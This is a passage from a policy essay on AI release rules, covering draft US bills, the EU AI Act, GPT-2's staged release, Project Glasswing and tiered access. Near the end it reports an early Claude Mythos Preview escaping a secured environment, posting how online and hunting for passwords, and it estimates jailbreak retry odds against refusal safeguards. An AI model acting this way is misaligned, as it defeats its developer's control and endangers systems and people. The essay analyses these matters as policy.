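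### Anthropic's draft bill

Four months later Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve either more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the developer may pay, would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

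The Commerce Department would then have to make its case to a federal judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Under such a law, Lutnick could not have taken Fable 5 offline by letter. The department also seems unlikely to have won in court, since the jailbreak had exposed only flaws that weaker models could find too.

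The government would have to prove a risk, which is easier than proving that harm will occur, and a judge might accept a fairly modest probability. But much would depend on how judges interpret "imminent". A model that makes a biological attack somewhat more likely over the next five years may not pose an imminent risk on any particular day.

The draft would also let developers use reliance on a model as a legal defence. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the judge would not be instructed to consider the harm of not blocking the model. A developer could therefore strengthen its case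 by signing up users quickly. Of the five instruments, the draft is the clearest example of early wide release making a later restriction legally harder.

Anthropic had been more open to strong powers in June, when its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) listed several ways to stop unsafe models. Under one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required risk reports, or if an outside evaluator had too little time or access to evaluate the model properly. The agency would not need to show that the model was dangerous, because the missing evidence would itself be the violation. It could seek a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

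Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the October draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language that left out some of what the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that shows lawmakers a bill is asking for what the bill contains, so a weak bill leads to a weaker compromise. After the leak, Cimino promised to rewrite the wording on overriding state laws. Hashim credits the draft for its rules on company security and on AI systems that escape containment, which are better than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. But Hashim also reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after being targeted by a capricious government. That seems plausible, since nearly every check in the blocking procedure would have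 helped Anthropic against the June order.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would put the burden of proof almost entirely on developers. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new department had written safety rules, and after that such systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Developers could not get approval for superintelligence itself, whatever evidence they offered. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

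The bill also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) counts six such traits, any one of which is enough for the ban to apply. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess such a system, and the penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. In a prosecution, the government would still have to prove that the system had the trait, but not that it was dangerous.

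Reason points out that the sponsors themselves describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers. If that description is right, the bill would outlaw products already on sale. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a developer might be able to keep a modified model. Even so, customers' reliance would hurt this proposal more than any of the others.

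The sponsors have a fair reason for wanting a legal duty. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders' office recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop development or delay models if the technology outran their safeguards, and argued that none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. (Anthropic's pause on new releases came almost three months later.)

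In November, Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, AI that designs and builds better AI. Restricting only this work would be politically convenient, because it happens inside a few companies and customers don't use it directly. Biologists who wanted a halt also tended to settle for halting a small part of the research.

### Europe's extra time for older models

The European Union's AI Act mixes the two rules. A developer can release a general-purpose model without asking permission but must document it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or recall a model, but it has to justify doing so.

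These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024, therefore got two extra years, while GPT-5, which came out five days after the cut-off, got none. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months for the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but left the 2027 date for older general-purpose models unchanged.

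A temporary extension is a much smaller concession than the permanent exemption that American chemical makers got in 1976. It also matters less for AI models than for chemicals, because hosted models rarely stay in use for long. OpenAI, for example, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about 18 months before the deadline. But people can keep running open-weight models indefinitely.

### Who should carry the burden?

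The best reason to put the burden of proof on the government is fear of arbitrary orders. Under an approval rule, an official who dislikes a company can hurt it by not deciding, and the company has nothing to appeal. Under a challenge rule, the product stays on sale while officials hesitate. American biologists have reason to worry about such delays, since the replacement for the 2025 suspension of their funding was due in 120 days and took 441.

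Due process is often given as a second reason, but it is compatible with either burden of proof. Ball compares the Fable 5 order with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must explain in detail and in writing what is wrong with a drug, may refuse it only for reasons set out in law, and faces appeals up to the courts. Yet the FDA applies an approval rule. A country could likewise require developers to prove safety and still protect them from a vindictive minister through written reasons and a right of appeal.

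Restrictions on AI models also raise free speech questions. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, discussed them in a review of the House's draft AI bill, days after the government had in effect shut down two models without public explanation. Courts are generally more suspicious of rules that require permission to publish than of penalties after publication, but whether releasing a model counts as publishing is unsettled.

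Approval also costs money, and large firms can spread the cost over more customers. To limit this advantage, Anthropic's framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Small companies would be exempt, including any that built a dangerous model cheaply. Foreign competition is harder to address, because a developer abroad can publish a model's weights while an American one waits for its licence.

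The first argument against a challenge rule is that the developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, while the government has to build its case from outside. Courts may also be too slow. GPT-5.6 went from a limited preview to public release in 13 days, and a contested court case could easily take longer. A late government win would still do some good against a hosted model, which the company can switch off, but almost none once a model's weights have been released.

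Weak evaluators would make this worse. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told critics of the Anthropic draft to expect auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome checks, because the draft sets no standards for them.

Splitting the burden of proof would meet most of these objections. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the judge, and the two can fall on different sides. A developer could be required to produce independent test results before release, and the government would then have to persuade a court that the results justify blocking it. Anthropic's June framework comes close to this and allows temporary emergency orders that lapse unless a court upholds them. This seems reasonable for hosted models. The argument for requiring approval in advance is much stronger for open weights above some level of danger, because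 no later order can undo their release.

### Are public expectations permissive?

Most Americans do not seem to want AI released as fast as companies can build it. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly in February. In late May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Republicans (66%), Democrats (71%) and independents (59%) also said too quickly.

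This contradicts the permissive deployment norm less than it might appear to, because people can expect something they dislike. The pollsters also asked about AI in general, and someone who thinks the industry is moving too fast may still be furious when a company takes away the model they use at work, as GPT-4o's users were.

The lock-in argument is mainly about regular users, but the headline figures can't show whether they think differently from everyone else. In another YouGov poll (2026), from February, 23% of Americans said they used AI regularly. About 36% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll did not say AI was developing too fast, so that group could in principle include every regular user.

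Younger adults use AI more, so differences by age give some indirect evidence of how use affects people's views. In the late May poll, 28% of people under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older people, but majorities of every age group said it was too fast. CBS News (2026) found younger Americans somewhat less pessimistic about jobs and suggested that familiarity might explain the difference. Using AI may therefore soften people's views a little, but it doesn't appear to reverse them.

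Trends over time also suggest that habitual use does not make people more permissive. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults using AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never used it fell from 51% to 38%. Yet Gallup (2026) reported that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled towards AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. Other things happened in those months, including a run of alarming incidents, so opinion might have cooled even more without the extra use.

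Legislators have done much less than these numbers suggest. The Associated Press judged in September that Congress had done little to rein in the industry, and considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that only one safety bill, which senators of both parties were still preparing, had any chance of passing before 2027. Bullock called the House draft behind the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

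Public attachment to new models does not explain that gap well. The review window shrank from 90 days to 30 without any poll of the public, at the request of companies and White House officials, who had investments and a policy of rapid growth to protect. This fits Pierson's account of path dependence, in which people who have organised around an arrangement defend it, better than it fits the idea that the public feels entitled to each new release.

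Voters can also favour caution without agreeing on a rule. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI. The same voters showed little agreement on who should regulate it, and release remains the default until a majority agrees on who developers must prove safety to.

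## Early restriction and gradual release as preparation for stronger models

While legislators argue over the burden of proof, AI companies have to decide how to prepare for models they may one day need to withhold. Some people want them to restrict models early, while little is at stake, so that restraint seems ordinary by the time a dangerous model arrives. Others want them to release a series of models, each slightly stronger than the last, so that developers, governments and users learn from each how to handle the next. OpenAI has tried both approaches, starting with GPT-2 in 2019.

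### The staged release of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published only a much smaller version of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and withheld the training data and training code. It expected good uses, such as writing assistants and better translation, but warned that people might also use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, mass-produce abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

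OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and called it an experiment. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated when to hold results back, and OpenAI expected AI researchers to need similar rules eventually. It also knew that other groups could copy the model, so withholding it would only limit who did so first and allow more time for discussion.

OpenAI did not decide to release the model in stages until May, according to MIT Technology Review. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

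| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Average credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | – |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions.)

The scores in the table come from Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied GPT-2 in partnership with OpenAI. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that the model wrote. In an early test with hand-picked samples, 72% of one group of readers found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. For the scores in the table, Kreps and McCain automated the whole process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away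 because the story seemed plausible.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced fairly consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but thought a system in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

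OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) attributed this interest to press coverage of the original announcement. The warning may therefore have briefly attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

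Researchers found that readers believed the text, extremists could adapt the model, and software could not reliably detect its output. OpenAI released the full model anyway, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and partly because the full model added so little to the previous version. The November version's credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than the August version's, but 0.84 points higher than the May version's. The last step looked harmless because OpenAI's staged release had divided the increase into small steps.

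By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, other developers had published larger language models, so holding it back longer would have protected hardly anyone. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release plan to give the field a test case of the complete process.

### The copy that Connor Leahy kept back

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours building a copy of the full GPT-2 on computers that Google lent to researchers for free. Leahy planned to publish it on 1 July 2019 and posted a long essay that defended the plan and invited anyone to show that it was a mistake. OpenAI staff talked to Leahy for an hour, but Leahy did not change the plan.

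Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, had more success. After talking to him, Leahy wrote that the decision was about more than GPT-2. He argued that somebody would eventually create something truly dangerous, and that the field needed accepted safety norms before then. Researchers under pressure to publish first should, in his view, be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears later turned out to be wrong. Six days after the first essay, Leahy announced that the copy would stay private.

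Leahy still stood by most of the original arguments about GPT-2 itself, so Leahy accepted the restriction mainly for the sake of the norm. Doing so sacrificed very little, because the copy had turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, and Leahy accepted that keeping it private was largely symbolic. Students at Brown University, who had also replicated GPT-2, published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

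A year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to replicate GPT-3 and in 2022 published the weights of a model with 20 billion parameters. This suggests that one act of restraint does little to commit even the person who chose it, though someone can believe in safety norms and still think a particular model is safe to publish.

### Did the caution waste credibility?

In 2019, some critics suspected a publicity stunt and thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, urged full release. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended the decision and argued that AI research could be sustainable only if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released.

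Five years later, Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and afterwards co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly with much better models, much later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI had also made claims it hadn't tested, such as that people would use the model to impersonate others.

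Clark suspected that the slow release had led to more copies of GPT-2, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. That fits Clark's suspicion, although nobody can know how many groups would have replicated it if OpenAI had published everything in February. Clark also estimated that training GPT-2 cost perhaps $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper that quickly.

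If the staged release was meant as practice, much of this criticism doesn't apply, because practice can succeed even if no danger appears. OpenAI had said in February that it was experimenting, and its decision to finish the staged release after larger models had come out is hard to explain in any other way. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, also rejects the idea that OpenAI was wrong to be careful. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that many security experts thanked the company for its caution.

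Early restrictions can serve as practice for stronger models only if people know they are practice. OpenAI expressed plenty of doubt when it announced its experiment with GPT-2, but much of the press reported that AI had become "too dangerous to release", so people remember the experiment as a failed prediction.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how a false alarm can reduce trust in a company's later warnings. Suppose people think a company is equally likely to be careful, in which case 80% of its warnings prove right, or to be chasing publicity, in which case 10% do. They should give its first warning a 45% chance of being right. If that warning proves false, the chance that the company is careful falls to 18%, and people should give the second warning a 23% chance of being right. If the second warning proves right, the chance that the company is careful rises to 64%, and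 people should give later warnings a 55% chance, which is higher than at the start.

The loss is large, but a company can recover from it. The danger is that the warning people discount could be the one that matters. Independent tests would help, because people could judge the model without judging the company.

The same complaint returned in 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and then released a safeguarded version. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and frequent critic of the industry, pointed out that several people who had announced GPT-2 now worked at Anthropic. His *The revenge of Claude Mythos* described their method as "scare, hype, release". The writer Cal Newport thought early outside tests suggested that Mythos was little more than a tuned version of an earlier model. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he proposed discounting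 AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had checked them.

Newport was right to ask for proof but wrong about what outside testing would show. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve a year earlier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also ranked it well ahead of the best public models.

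### What became of the precedent

Several developers followed OpenAI's example in 2019. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their fake-news generator Grover in steps, and the start-up Hugging Face decided not to publish its large version of GPT-2. The machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen thought OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was pointless because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might be useful as a precedent.

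The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the idea never caught on, because the industry chose to test models, add safeguards and then release them. OpenAI did keep GPT-3 behind an API, but it also had commercial reasons for doing so. Some groups also reacted against restricted access. BigScience, for example, published the weights of its language model BLOOM in 2022 so that academics could study it.

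This agrees with Shevlane, who concluded from the history of GPT-2 and later cases that the existing scientific field is an insecure foundation for new forms of governance. The field lost most of what it had practised, though some of the people involved retained it. Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both signed the GPT-2 announcement, and Anthropic later made the best-known decision since then to withhold a model. That may be coincidence, since people who worry about misuse are likely to withhold models even without that experience.

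Anthropic also gave stronger evidence for its 2026 decision than OpenAI had for GPT-2, when Clark complained of strong claims based on thin evidence. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, whereas its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts. The software developer Simon Willison noted that calling a model too dangerous is a great way to create buzz, but he still expected the caution over Mythos to be warranted.

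### OpenAI's case for gradual deployment

OpenAI now defends the opposite approach. In early 2025, its *How we think about safety and alignment* explained that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work, to arrive in a sudden leap. In that case, developers could learn only caution from weaker systems, and OpenAI says this is why it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

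On this view, releasing models gives the developer evidence about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and lets people enjoy the benefits. But if a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit the model to trusted users, keep it in a controlled setting, or release only things it had made.

There is evidence that deployment reveals problems developers did not anticipate. After about two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. In July 2026 it described a model built for long tasks that failed in ways OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned those failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) presents this as support for gradual deployment.

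The episode supports letting a few people use a model before many do. But the model had only limited use inside the company, so the episode doesn't support releasing a model to the public. A supporter of early restriction could also cite it.

Brundage disputed the history in OpenAI's post. He said that none of the caution over GPT-2 came from expecting a sudden leap, and that releasing the model in stages, with lessons at each step, was already gradual deployment. He seems right about the method, so the two approaches differ less than OpenAI suggests. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Brundage feared that, under the standard the post set up, the company would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

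MIRI rejected the approach altogether. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, it argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, its builders should wait until they know how to avoid that, because they can't learn from a mistake nobody survives. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that OpenAI's next system might be very different from its last.

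Events in 2026 partly support Trager. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox test, up from two for Opus 4.6. The gain was smaller on the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, where the average rose from 16 of the 32 stages to 22. A company would have thought its experience with Opus 4.6 a decent guide to Mythos if it relied on the second test, but not if it relied on the first.

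### Growing used to rising risk

People may also get used to danger as it rises in small steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance after studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, but because the shuttle came back safely each time, they came to regard the damage as acceptable.

A run of safe releases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose each release carried the same chance of catastrophe and ten in a row caused none. At 95% confidence, we could rule out only chances above about 26% per release. The next model is also more capable than the last ten, so its chance of catastrophe could be higher.

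Some events in 2026 seem to fit this pattern. Anthropic was selling a model of the Mythos class two months after withholding one. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of its own safety framework. OpenAI also reported that its ability to monitor the model by reading its written reasoning had declined substantially. The company already had paying customers for the previous model, and it released this one within weeks. Marcus, a critic, showed the same habit of mind when he remarked that the world had not ended two months after Mythos, since the restriction might be part of the reason nothing happened.

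Other evidence counts against the worry that people are getting used to the danger. Polls on the pace of AI show that the public has not relaxed, and Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models in November. Companies also added protections as the danger rose, so they weren't simply tolerating more of it. The worry fits companies' release decisions better than public opinion, but even there it is hard to tell whether companies released models out of habit or because their safeguards had improved.

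### Project Glasswing as a test

Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 63 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain the security of open-source software, which many products depend on.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what the partners did with their access. A newly found software flaw usually gets an entry in a public register that records the product, the date and often the finder. Mosk collected about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. The study follows 13 firms with access: the twelve launch partners (Anthropic counted itself as one) and IBM, which joined in May.

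Anthropic had chosen its partners for their importance, which made it hard to find firms to compare them with. Mosk used 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, because Anthropic's terms had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. The study compares how much disclosures changed in each group after the launch. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and repeating the analysis with a false launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

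| Outcome for firms with access | Change relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | More than doubled, about 36 extra per firm each month |
| High-impact flaws disclosed | About two and a half times as many |
| Time taken to fix reported flaws | No detectable slowdown |
| Share of flaws exploited within a month | Down by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% |
| Share that attackers were already exploiting when disclosed | Down by about 70% |

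Outside researchers, whom companies pay for each flaw they report, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. Because they kept looking for flaws, the project may have indirectly helped firms outside it.

The fall in exploitation is less impressive than it looks, because the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change compared with a second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms. For example, if attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If firms then publish 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share falls below 0.6%. The partners seem to have found and fixed flaws that attackers hadn't yet discovered, which is still valuable because attackers with better models might have found them later.

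Mosk lists other limits. The register contains only published flaws. A vendor's fix protects only customers who install it, and the data don't show whether they do. Chinese firms work under stricter disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that these changed around the launch.

The study also can't show whether restricting Mythos was better than releasing it publicly, because it only compares firms with and without access. Access clearly helped defenders. Withholding the model from everyone else may also have helped, but that depends on what attackers would have done with it, which nobody observed.

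Nine weeks was probably too short, since researchers who report a flaw commonly give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, and most were still undisclosed when it ended. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that research between the stages of a release generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Fable 5's blocks on hacking therefore had to provide much of the protection that a longer delay would have provided.

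### One model, several tiers

Anthropic sells one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and gives it to vetted partners, with fewer blocks, as Mythos 5. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the company expected the public version to block legitimate work less often over time.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra, which it rated at the highest level of danger. The version on general sale can write and review code but lacks the most advanced hacking functions, which were the reason for the rating.

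Tiers do seem to make restriction politically easier. People who buy Fable 5 have never had the blocked abilities, so they lose nothing. Most customers keep nearly everything they want, which made a restriction easier to pass in the earlier worked example, and the people with the best claim to the rest can apply for it. The company can also tighten a block while keeping the model available. Anthropic did this in July, and it caused a much smaller row than the earlier shutdown.

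Once access is tiered, people dispute who gets into the upper tier. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, and the independent researchers who had found many of the flaws in those firms' products were left with weaker tools. Chinese firms could not join, although people all over the world use their phones and network equipment. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. Partners who depend on the developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that worry. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let such a board choose.

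Vetted users can also come to rely on their access, and they are better organised than the public. If a company had to withdraw an upper tier of access from banks and network operators that use it for defence, they might oppose the change more effectively than millions of chatbot users would.

### When the safeguards fail

A jailbreak gives its user something like the vetted tier's access through the public tier. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's hacking jailbreaks. If that rate applied independently to each attempt, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds other safeguards, including monitoring that can catch a user who keeps trying. But because users can retry, a high refusal rate alone can't keep the tiers separate.

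A company that hosts its model can block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but a failure can still cause the political problems that tiers were meant to avoid. The June order against Fable 5 stopped both tiers at once, including the one for vetted users who were supposed to have the dangerous abilities, although officials could then restore that tier first.

Tiered access works only if the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the rest. This is fairly easy when the ability is attacking a particular network, and much harder when it is a skill that nearly every task uses. If a model is dangerous because it plans well over several weeks, or because it can do most of the work of improving AI, the developer has no small set of requests to block.

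Vetting users doesn't help if the model itself misbehaves. During Anthropic's internal testing, an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a secured environment, got onto the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Another early version searched running programs for passwords to internal services. The company reported that such behaviour became rarer in the final version but that its consequences could be worse, because the model was more capable. Everyone with access in these cases was a trusted user. Limiting access reduces how often such a model runs and how many systems it can reach, but the developer's own staff are already the narrowest tier of access.

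For a model like that, the developer has to decide whether anyone should run it at all. Project Glasswing gave companies no practice at this, because the partners got the model and Anthropic could expect to sell it to them later. GPT-2 was slightly better practice, since for a few months OpenAI withheld the full model from nearly everyone who wanted it. But OpenAI was then a small company with no product to sell, others could soon copy the model, and the decision did the company little harm beyond some mockery.
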